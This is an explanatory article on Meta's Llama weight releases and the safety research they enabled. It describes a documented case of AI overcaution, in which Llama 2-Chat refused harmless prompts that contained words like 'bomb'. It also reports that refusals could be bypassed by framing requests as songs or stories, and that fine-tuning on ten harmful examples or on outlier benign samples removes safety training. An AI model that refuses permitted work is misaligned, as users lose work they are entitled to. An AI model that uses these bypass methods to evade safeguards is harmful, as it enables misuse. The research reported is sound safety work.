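# The Llama weight releases and the growth of safety research based on fine-tuning and model internals

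## What model weights are and what outside researchers could study before 2023

In 2023, the American company Meta began releasing Llama, a family of large language models, which are programs that generate text by predicting one piece after another. The first version leaked onto the internet in March. In July, Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a set of conversational models trained to decline harmful requests, for anyone to download. The accompanying paper, *Llama 2* (2023), suggested that these models might be a suitable substitute for the closed ones that companies ran on their own servers. Researchers outside the large laboratories could now retrain a capable chat model and examine and change its internal workings, and much AI safety research since then has used these methods.

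### Weights, base models and chat models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these predictions:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The program produces text by picking a token according to the probabilities, appending it and repeating. Most of the computation is multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices, whose entries are the model's weights. Training sets the weights. The trained model consists of these weights and the architecture, which is the fixed sequence of operations. Anyone with the weights, the code for the architecture and enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its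 weights, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer has published the training data.

A base model is a model that has only learned to predict text. It continues a document plausibly, which often differs from answering a question. For example, Meta released OPT-175B, a base model with 175 billion weights, in 2022. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the model was given a direct instruction, it tended to write an imaginary dialogue beginning with the instruction instead of carrying it out.

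Further training turns a base model into a chat model, one that follows instructions in conversation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with its base model GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and trained the model on these answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the chat model answered another 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its weights to favour answers that the reward model scored highly. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as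 many weights.

Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches a chat model to decline harmful requests. It can use the same two kinds of data, with demonstrations that pair a dangerous request with a polite refusal and raters who rank a refusal above an answer that complies. To measure the result, researchers usually send the model a list of harmful requests and report the refusal rate, which is the share it declines. Some instead have a second model grade each answer and report the harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers that get the worst grade.

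### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt x with a chosen answer y, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make the chosen answers more probable. The quantity that it minimises, the loss, is

loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every token of every chosen answer. If the model gives the next token of the answer a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds about 4.6. The procedure computes the gradient, which tells how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next batch of examples.

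The formula does not depend on whether the chosen answers are good, so the procedure that teaches a model to refuse will also teach it to comply if given different examples. Without some way to fine-tune a capable chat model, nobody could test how many examples it takes to reverse its safety training or how much else changes in the process.

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive, because the computer has to hold several extra numbers for each weight during training. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way around most of this cost. Their method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. Take one matrix W in the model, which turns an input vector x into an output h = Wx. LoRA replaces this with

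h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is small. B starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. Training changes only A and B.

A matrix of 8192 by 8192 has 67.1 million entries. With a rank of 8, B and A each have 8192 × 8 = 65,536 entries, which makes 131,072 trainable numbers, or about 0.2% of the original. On GPT-3, where the matrices have a rank of up to 12,288, Hu and colleagues found that even a rank of one or two could be enough for the tasks they tried. Memory use during training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file that stores the result of the fine-tuning shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Adding the product BA to W after training gives a model of the same size and speed as the original.

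LoRA still requires holding the frozen model in memory, which for GPT-3 took 350 gigabytes. It helps most when the starting model is fairly small.

### Activations and directions

The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but the activations change. Activations are the numbers that the model computes on the way to its prediction, and they form one long vector for each token at each layer.

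In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, these vectors have a convenient structure. The model first turns a token into a vector. Each layer then reads this vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, give the rule for one layer, which in slightly simplified notation is

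sₗ = sₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here sₗ is the vector after layer l. The term aₗ comes from the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and mₗ comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the first vector and everything the layers have added so far, and does no processing of its own. Earlier layers use it to pass information to later ones, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The vector contains a few hundred numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

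The layers communicate by adding vectors, and the linear representation hypothesis holds that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) restates an older example from word vectors, in which the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" is close to "king" minus "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. A researcher can look for such a direction by collecting activations on two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as true and false statements, and subtracting one set's average from the other's. Another way is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict whether the concept is present.

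Researchers can also use a direction v to control, or steer, a model's output. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) describes the simplest method, which is to add v to the residual stream while the model runs and see whether the output moves towards the concept. Steering is a useful test because a probe can detect information in the activations that the model does not use. If adding v changes the model's behaviour, the direction has at least some causal influence.

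How far the hypothesis holds is still open. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) treats concepts as usually one-dimensional but allows that more complex structures can appear. It also notes that there are far more distinct concepts than dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ on when two representations count as the same. Most of the experiments on Llama require only the weaker claim that some directions, however one finds them, let a researcher predict and change what a model does.

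### What each kind of access allows

All of these experiments need the activations or the weights. Companies that keep their weights private usually offer API access, where the user sends text to the company's servers and gets text back. Some also let customers upload examples and fine-tune a model that stays on those servers. White-box access means being able to read and change the weights and activations directly. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) and *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) both work out which research methods need which kind of access. The table draws on both papers.

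| Experiment | Plain API | API with fine-tuning | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the refusal rate on test requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search for prompts that defeat safety training, by hand or by trial and error | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retrain on chosen examples | No | Yes, with the methods on offer | Yes, with any method |
| Use gradients to search for such prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Read activations and train probes | No | No | Yes |
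| Steer the model by changing activations | No | No | Yes |
| Compare or edit individual weights | No | No | Yes |
| Keep a fixed copy so that others can repeat the work | No | No | Yes |

The table leaves out an intermediate option, described by Casper and colleagues, in which outsiders can run any computation they like on a model through a controlled interface but cannot copy the weights. In principle, then, this kind of research does not require public release. But as of January 2024, they knew of no outside audit of a leading company's model that had gone beyond queries and some limited documentation. Researchers who download the weights still lack information about the training data unless the developer publishes that too.

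Researchers who use a model through an API do not know exactly what system they are testing. Zhang and colleagues compared OPT-175B with Davinci, OpenAI's API version of GPT-3, at detecting hate speech, and OPT-175B did far better. They suggested two possible reasons, one of which was that OpenAI had added safety controls to the API that the original GPT-3 lacked, but they could not check. The owner can also withdraw a service. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will no longer be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

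Bucknall and Trager write that companies have a commercial interest in keeping weights private, and that a gated model is much easier to protect against misuse. The second reason is hard to dismiss because the access that lets researchers study how safety training fails also lets anyone else remove that training.

### The open models of early 2023

Open-weight language models existed well before Llama. OpenAI released GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion weights, in 2019. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, followed with GPT-J at 6 billion and GPT-NeoX at 20 billion. In May 2022 Meta offered OPT models of up to 66 billion weights for download and made the 175-billion version available to researchers on request. BigScience, an open collaboration with more than 1,200 registered participants, built the 176-billion-weight BLOOM with computing time from a French public grant.

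*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) ran 30 models through the same tests and found that the 10 open models were consistently less accurate than the best of the others. OPT and BLOOM had narrowed the gap a good deal within a year. But the most accurate model was OpenAI's text-davinci-002, available only through an API, and a much smaller closed model from Anthropic also ranked in the top three. Apart from some smaller OpenAI variants, these two were the only models in the study trained to follow instructions.

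The missing training probably hindered safety research more than the gap in accuracy did. Zhang and colleagues found that OPT-175B produced toxic text more readily than Davinci, and they chose not to apply the known remedies because they aimed to replicate GPT-3. Le Scao and colleagues fine-tuned a version of BLOOM on a large mixture of language tasks with written prompts. Such training makes a model more useful, but it is not designed to teach refusal and is a poor substitute for human feedback. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of such tasks, raters clearly preferred the model trained on feedback. The capable chat models trained to refuse, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, were closed.

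Researchers could still learn a lot from the older models. Meng and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-weight version, stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle in Seattle. They first ran the model normally and recorded its activations. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the tokens of the subject's name, which cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored a single activation vector from the first run. Restoring the vector at layer 15, on the last token of the name, recovered an average of 8.7 points, and most of the effect at that position came from the feed-forward networks. To test this finding, they edited the model. A rank-one change to one feed-forward matrix, which has the same form as the smallest possible LoRA update, could make the model place the Space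 Needle in Paris. Across 10,000 edits on a standard test, the altered model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied a narrower question in a still smaller model, GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven groups, some of which copy the right name to the output while others suppress the repeated one. They believed this was the largest end-to-end attempt at the time to explain a natural behaviour of a language model in terms of its parts, though their own checks still indicated gaps in the explanation. GPT-2 small does not fully master even this modest task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured its accuracy at 79.7%.

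Both studies needed white-box access, and they show that researchers can trace a behaviour to particular parts of a network and then test the explanation by intervening on those parts. Neither team could have studied how a model refuses a harmful request, because GPT-2 and GPT-J had never learned to refuse. Bucknall and Trager interviewed AI researchers in 2023 and found that limited access had led some to drop whole lines of work, including attempts to understand behaviour that only the most capable systems show.

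## From the 2023 leak to Llama 3: how capable chat models became available

### LLaMA and the leak

Meta also gave limited access as its reason for sharing its first Llama models. *Introducing LLaMA* (February 24, 2023) argued that few researchers could study how large language models work because few had the resources to train and run them. Meta offered four base models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, under a noncommercial licence. Academics, governments, civil society groups and industry laboratories could apply for access, and Meta decided case by case.

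The models were small for what they could do. An influential earlier analysis had recommended training a model of 10 billion weights on about 200 billion tokens, but *LLaMA* (2023) reports that a model of 7 billion weights was still improving after a trillion tokens. Training for that long costs more, but the developer pays only once, and everyone who runs the model afterwards benefits from its smaller size. The version with 13 billion weights outperformed GPT-3, which is more than ten times as large, on most benchmarks and could run on a single graphics processor (GPU).

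About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a torrent of the weights on the forum 4chan. A torrent lets users download files from each other instead of from a central server. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to March 3, while Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates it to Thursday, March 2. According to Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, whoever made the torrent had accidentally included the personal download link that Meta had sent them. Presser said he passed the link on and Meta disabled it within two hours. He said he then spent 90 minutes copying all the files to a commercial storage service and published a script that downloaded them from there. An engineer who compared the leaked files with the official ones told The Verge that they matched.

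Meta did not deny the leak. *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, an article in the magazine Vice, quotes a statement in which a Meta spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance of responsibility and openness. Meta also asked Hugging Face, a site where people share models, to remove copies. On March 20 it sent the code-hosting site GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's script (Meta, 2023), which GitHub applied to the script's whole network of 403 repositories, most of them copies that other users had made. These requests made the weights harder to find but could not remove the copies that people already had.

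### The dispute in March

Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called open-sourcing such models a terrible idea. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who worried more generally that nobody knows everything these models can do, so each widely distributed model is another chance for someone to discover a dangerous capability after it is too late to withdraw the model. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought the leak had combined the worst of closed and open release, since the model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who went looking for it.

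Supporters of openness argued that developers can only find vulnerabilities and build safeguards if many people test the systems, and that secrecy would leave a few companies in control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor questioned the predictions of misuse. They wrote that only slightly less capable models, such as GPT-J, had been public for years, and that they knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. They also doubted that the cost of writing text held spammers back, because the hard part is finding the few people who will fall for a scam. They thought people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few more months. They took no position on whether companies should release their models.

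This is decent evidence against Ladish's prediction, at least for spam. It is much weaker evidence against Clark's argument, because a few quiet years with GPT-J show little about what people could do with a much stronger model. Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, told The Verge about a separate problem. Meta had shared the weights in good faith, she said, and the leak could make companies less willing to share anything with researchers again.

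### llama.cpp, Alpaca and Vicuna

On March 10, Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, published llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a laptop. It relies on quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. Models usually use 16 bits per weight, so 7 billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes. With 4 bits, the program rounds each weight to one of 16 levels and keeps a shared scaling factor for each small group of weights. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) describes running two of the resulting models on a laptop: the 7-billion-weight model, at 4 gigabytes, and the 13-billion-weight model, at just under 8. Within three days, other users had the smaller model working on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer, at about ten seconds per token, and on a phone at 26 seconds. Willison later recalled that Gerganov had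 written the program in an evening and warned in its documentation that it might not work correctly.

LLaMA was still a base model, so running it at home did not give people a chatbot. Presser, who posted the full text of an interview with The Verge under the username shawwn, expected it would take someone about a year to turn the model into something like ChatGPT.

A rough chat model took a week. On March 13, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) presented a version of the 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned at Stanford on 52,000 instructions with answers. The team generated the answers with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 instead of paying contractors, and estimated that reproducing the model would cost under $600. In a preliminary evaluation on single instructions, Alpaca behaved much like text-davinci-003. The announcement by Stanford CRFM (2023), the team's research centre, also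 said that they had not designed adequate safety measures and that the model was not ready for general use. The team soon took down the public demonstration. They published their code but held back the weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article.

On March 30, 2023, LMSYS, a group of academic researchers, released *Vicuna*. They had fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, for around $300. GPT-4, used as the judge, rated Vicuna's quality at more than 90% of ChatGPT's. The team called this test "fun and non-scientific", and its result should probably count for little, but the $300 figure shows how cheap it had become to turn a base model into a chat model once someone else had paid for the base model.

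Other people wanted chat models that refused nothing. Some hobbyists deleted the refusals from collections of ChatGPT's answers, fine-tuned LLaMA on the rest, and released the results as "uncensored" models. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer who had obtained the weights legitimately, connected the 13-billion-parameter model to the chat service Discord under the name BasedGPT without fine-tuning it. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that users prompted it to produce hate speech.

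### What the leaked model lacked

On June 6, the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the leak. They acknowledged that access to the full model allows research and testing that closed systems do not, and that open models could keep a few companies from dominating the field. But they complained that Meta had apparently made no serious risk assessment and had done little to stop LLaMA from helping with crime. They reported that ChatGPT declined to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needs money to get out of trouble, while LLaMA wrote it. They added that a company can respond to abuse by updating a model on its own servers, but not one that others have downloaded.

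The example compares a chat model trained to refuse with a base model that was not. The senators could reasonably object to Meta sharing a model without that training. It also meant that researchers studying safety training had no safeguards in LLaMA to remove, measure or look for in the activations.

The community's chat models only partly filled the gap. Alpaca and Vicuna were trained on text that OpenAI's models had written, so they could learn to refuse by imitation, but nobody had systematically trained them to handle dangerous requests. Meta's raters later tested several chat models on about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and Vicuna was among those with the most violations. Researchers would therefore have learned little about the safeguards on commercial products by making Vicuna comply with harmful requests.

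### Llama 2: base and chat models in pairs

Meta released Llama 2 on July 18, 2023, as base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights and a Llama 2-Chat version of each. Meta had also trained base and chat versions with 34 billion weights, but delayed releasing them because it had not had enough time for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the largest base model scored 68.9, close to the 70.0 of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but far below GPT-4's 86.4. Human raters compared the helpfulness of the largest chat model and ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts, preferring Llama 2-Chat in 36% of cases and calling 31.5% a tie. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks, and on coding benchmarks the base model was well behind GPT-3.5. Still, outsiders could now download a chat model that many people would have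 found about as useful as ChatGPT in ordinary conversation.

The pairs mattered for research because each chat model started from the base model of the same size. Researchers can compare the two models' activations on the same prompt, or subtract one set of weights from the other, and attribute the differences to the later training. But that training included far more work on helpfulness than on safety, and Meta did not release a version trained only to be helpful, so a difference between the two models may have nothing to do with refusal.

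Meta also chose not to filter toxic text out of the base models' training data. A classifier flagged about 0.2% of the documents in a sample as probably toxic. *Llama 2* gives two reasons for keeping such text: a model that has seen hate speech is more useful for detecting it, and safety training seemed to need fewer examples when the earlier data was less heavily filtered. On one standard test, the largest base model produced toxic text in 24.6% of cases and the corresponding chat model in 0.01%. Almost all of this reduction came from later training, which anyone with the weights could now try to undo.

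### How Meta trained Llama 2-Chat to refuse

**Demonstrations.** Meta's annotators first wrote prompts that might provoke a harmful answer. Each prompt combined a risk category, such as criminal activity, hateful content or unqualified medical advice, with a style of attack, such as role play, a false premise or misspelling. The annotators then wrote the answer the model should give, which had to address any immediate danger, explain the risks and, if possible, add safe information. Meta fine-tuned the base models on 27,540 demonstrations, which included these examples but mostly taught general helpfulness. After a few thousand safety demonstrations, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's, and Meta switched to collecting preferences.

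Meta trained two reward models on human preference data. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose the better one and marked how much better it was. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons across helpfulness and safety. It left out of the safety data any case where the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. In the remaining safety comparisons, both answers were safe in 47%, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred answer was safe in 18%.

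Where OpenAI had used a single reward model, Meta trained one for helpfulness and another for safety, because a detailed answer to a dangerous question can be helpful and unsafe at the same time. The training of each one minimises

loss = − log σ(s₁ − s₂ − m)

Here s₁ is the reward model's score for the preferred answer, s₂ is its score for the other, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin m is larger when the annotator had a strong preference. With a margin of zero, two equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and a lead of 3 for the preferred answer reduces it to 0.05. The finished safety model agreed with the annotators on 94.3% of the safety comparisons where they considered one answer significantly better, but only 55.3% of those where they saw almost no difference.

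**Reinforcement learning.** Meta then combined the two scores into one reward:

reward = safety score, if the prompt carries a risk tag or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

An answer below the threshold earns no reward for helpfulness. On Meta's test data, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it. The risk tags, which Meta attached to prompts that might lead to unsafe answers, covered some of the rest. Meta also rescaled the reward and subtracted a penalty that grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the starting model. This makes the model less likely to produce strange answers that score well but that people dislike.

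The chat models went through five rounds of this training. In the earlier rounds, the 70-billion-parameter model generated several answers to each prompt, and Meta used the reward models to select the best ones for fine-tuning. Meta trained the smaller models on the large model's best answers instead of their own, so the three sizes are not independent examples of safety training. The last round added PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the model after each batch of answers.

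A request much like the senators' example shows the effect. When asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, an early version that had learned only from demonstrations wrote one. The final version refused and explained why.

A model often answers more safely if the prompt begins with an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant". In context distillation, Meta put such instructions before risky prompts, collected the answers, and fine-tuned the model to give the same answers without the instructions. This could make answers vague and preachy on prompts the model already handled well, so Meta kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

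More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights, red-teamed the models by trying to make them give unsafe answers. They found, for example, that early versions that refused a direct request would often comply if it was written as a song or a story. Meta used the results for further training. Over several rounds, the number of successful prompts per tester per hour on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45. On average, about 90% of the prompts that had worked on one version failed on the next. The testing covered only answers in English.

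Meta trained six versions of Llama 2-Chat with different amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples, alongside roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples. More safety data greatly improved safety scores and left the average helpfulness score unchanged, but the models also refused more harmless requests. They refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much higher share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack". Llama 2-Chat sometimes reacted to a word like "bomb" whatever the request was about, which suggests that refusal depended partly on superficial features of the prompt.

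In the final comparison on roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, Llama 2-Chat had about the same number of violations as the other models, including ChatGPT, or fewer. *Llama 2* cautions that Meta's own content standards probably favoured its models. A more serious limitation is that all of these tests used prompts alone and left the model's weights fixed. The chapters on safety and release strategy discuss misuse and advise developers to do further safety tuning for their own products, but they do not consider users who fine-tune the chat model to remove its refusals. Testing with prompts covers most of what an outsider can do to a model that runs only on its owner's servers. Llama 2-Chat's users could also change the weights, and by the autumn several groups had tested how few examples it took to undo the safety training.

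### The licence

The first LLaMA was licensed for noncommercial research only. Llama 2's licence also allowed commercial use, and it let users modify the models and distribute the modified versions. Meta attached three main conditions. Users had to follow an acceptable use policy, which forbids illegal uses and various harmful ones. Companies whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed separate permission. And nobody could use Llama 2 or its outputs to improve another large language model, unless that model was based on Llama 2.

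Because of these restrictions, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, disputes Meta's description of Llama as open source. Llama 2 is an open-weight model, which is enough for most safety research. A laboratory could fine-tune the model, publish the result and let others check it. Nobody could safely do this with the leaked files, because Meta was sending out copyright notices.

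The third condition inconvenienced researchers because it prevented them from using Llama 2 as a cheap source of training examples for other models, as the Stanford team had used text-davinci-003. Meta dropped this ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and asked instead that the name of any model trained on Llama's answers begin with "Llama".

Meta can sue a company for violating the acceptable use policy, but the policy does not technically prevent misuse, and Meta cannot see what someone does with a copy of the weights on a private computer. Any technical protection has to be in the weights themselves, and how well they can provide it became one of the main questions of later research.

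### Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3

| Release | Date | Billions of weights | Versions | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 24, 2023 | 7, 13, 33, 65 | Base | No |
| Llama 2 | July 18, 2023 | 7, 13, 70 | Base and chat | Yes, with conditions |
| Llama 3 | April 18, 2024 | 8, 70 | Base and chat | Yes, with conditions |
| Llama 3.1 | July 23, 2024 | 8, 70, 405 | Base and chat | Yes, with conditions |
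| Llama 3.2 | September 25, 2024 | 1, 3, 11, 90 | Base and chat | Yes, with conditions |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | 70 | Chat | Yes, with conditions |

With Llama 3, Meta continued to train small models for a very long time. It used about 15 trillion tokens, more than seven times as many as for Llama 2, and more than 10 million human-annotated examples for the chat versions. Zuckerberg described the 8-billion-parameter model as nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits per weight, the older model takes up 140 gigabytes and needs several GPUs, while the new one takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on one. Researchers could now fine-tune a much more capable model dozens of times, or record its activations on thousands of prompts, on the same hardware as before.

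Llama 3.1 extended the range upward with a 405-billion-parameter model, which was much larger than any earlier Llama and which Meta presented as competitive with the best closed models of the time. All three sizes could read up to 128,000 tokens at once, against about 8,000 for Llama 3. The smallest has 32 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, while the largest has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384. This range let researchers check whether a finding about a small model also held for one fifty times its size from the same family, which matters because the systems that worry people most are large.

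The largest model was hard to use in practice. Its weights take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits, more than the 640 gigabytes of a server with eight of the 80-gigabyte GPUs common at the time, and even LoRA fine-tuning requires keeping all of them in memory. Quantization makes the model small enough to fit on such a server, with some loss of accuracy. For a university group, the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models were usually the realistic choices.

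Meta also published safety tools for the models. The best known is Llama Guard, first released in December 2023, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned to classify text. Given a list of forbidden categories and either a user's request or a chat model's answer, it labels the text safe or unsafe and names any category it violates. Developers can use it to block requests before they reach the chat model and to check answers before users see them. New versions came with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 also added Prompt Guard, a small classifier that looks for attempts to bypass a model's instructions.

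These tools gave researchers a free and reproducible way to grade thousands of answers that they would otherwise have had to read themselves or send to a closed model. They are much weaker as protection for open weights. Llama Guard runs as a separate program, so a company can use it to keep its own product safe, but a person who downloads the chat model can leave it out.

Llama 3.3 was a single chat model with 70 billion parameters, and Meta described its performance as similar to that of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It gave researchers most of the largest Llama's ability at about a sixth of the size. Meta did not release a new base model with it, so the closest base model for comparing Llama 3.3 before and after safety training is the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

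## Autumn 2023: small amounts of fine-tuning undo safety training

In October 2023, about three months after Meta released Llama 2-Chat, several groups of researchers reported that they had removed most of its refusals by fine-tuning. This was unsurprising, since Meta had also used further training to teach the model to refuse. Pranav Gade, who worked on one of the studies, had been quite sure that it would work to some degree but did not know what resources it would take. In Interconnects' *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, an AI researcher recalled expecting it to take a few months of research and some interesting new training methods, but it took much less.

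### Ten harmful examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, ran the widest range of experiments. They fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2-Chat model, with 7 billion weights, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI had recently begun to let customers fine-tune through its API. They tested the models before and after fine-tuning on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, using the request, the usage policy and a grading guide. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, the most harmful score.

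The original Llama model gave one such answer in 330, a harmfulness rate of 0.3%. After fine-tuning on ten harmful requests with compliant answers, the rate was 50.0%. With 50 examples it was 80.3%, and with 100 it was 80.0%. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so fine-tuning had made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests in general, not only the ones it was trained on. Meta's safety training had used about a thousand times as many examples as the largest of these fine-tuning sets.

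Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, found the same pattern in models from other developers. They fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations on 100 harmful examples each, then tested them on 200 questions from three categories of harm that the examples had not covered. Before fine-tuning, the models answered between 0% and 25.5% of the questions. Afterwards they answered between 98.0% and 99.5%. The two Llama 2-Chat models were the only ones that started at 0%, but their final scores were in the same range as the rest, so Meta's more thorough safety training had given them no visible extra resistance. The training examples were all in English, but the altered 13-billion-weight Llama model also answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French.

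These rates are higher than those Qi and colleagues reported, partly because Yang and colleagues counted any answer that was not a refusal, while Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the worst possible score.

### Damage from ordinary data

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on data that nobody had selected for harm. One dataset was Alpaca, which the Stanford team had used to train its model of the same name. Another was Dolly, a similar public collection. For Llama, they followed the settings that Meta recommends to its users. Training on Alpaca raised Llama's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 16.1%, or from 1 answer in 330 to 53. Training on Dolly raised it from 0.6% to 12.1%. With a third dataset, which teaches a model to answer questions about images, it went from 0% to 18.8%. (The starting rates differ a little because each dataset comes with its own standard instruction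 to the model.)

This result is more surprising and in some ways more worrying. People who train a model on harmful examples are trying to remove its refusals, but people who train it on Alpaca want a better assistant and may not know that they should test its safety again. Qi and colleagues describe a company that fine-tunes a chat model as a tutor for high school students and trusts its original safety training.

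After fine-tuning on any of the ordinary datasets, both models became more likely to answer requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than requests in most other categories. Qi and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the developers had used fewer safety examples for these topics or because of the text the base models had learned from. They suggested that fine-tuning might weaken safety because the model forgets its earlier training as it learns something new, or because data that rewards only helpfulness pushes it towards complying with everything. Later research on why safety training is fragile took up both ideas.

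An average over a whole dataset does not show whether the damage comes from all the examples or mostly from a few. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on this in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*. They searched Alpaca and Dolly for harmless examples that were statistical outliers for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat, and fine-tuned the model on 100 of them. They then tested it on the 330 requests from Qi and colleagues and reported its average score on the same five-point scale.

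| Fine-tuning data | Average harmfulness score, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.18 |
| 100 random examples from Alpaca | 1.13 |
| All of Alpaca | 1.38 |
| 100 outliers from Alpaca | 3.47 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 3.55 |

A hundred random examples did no measurable damage, while a hundred outliers did almost as much as a hundred harmful examples. Results for Dolly were similar, with scores of 1.21 for random examples and 3.71 for outliers. This suggests that when an ordinary dataset weakens a model's refusals, a small part of the data may cause most of the effect. Toxicity filters cannot identify these examples before training because they contain nothing toxic.

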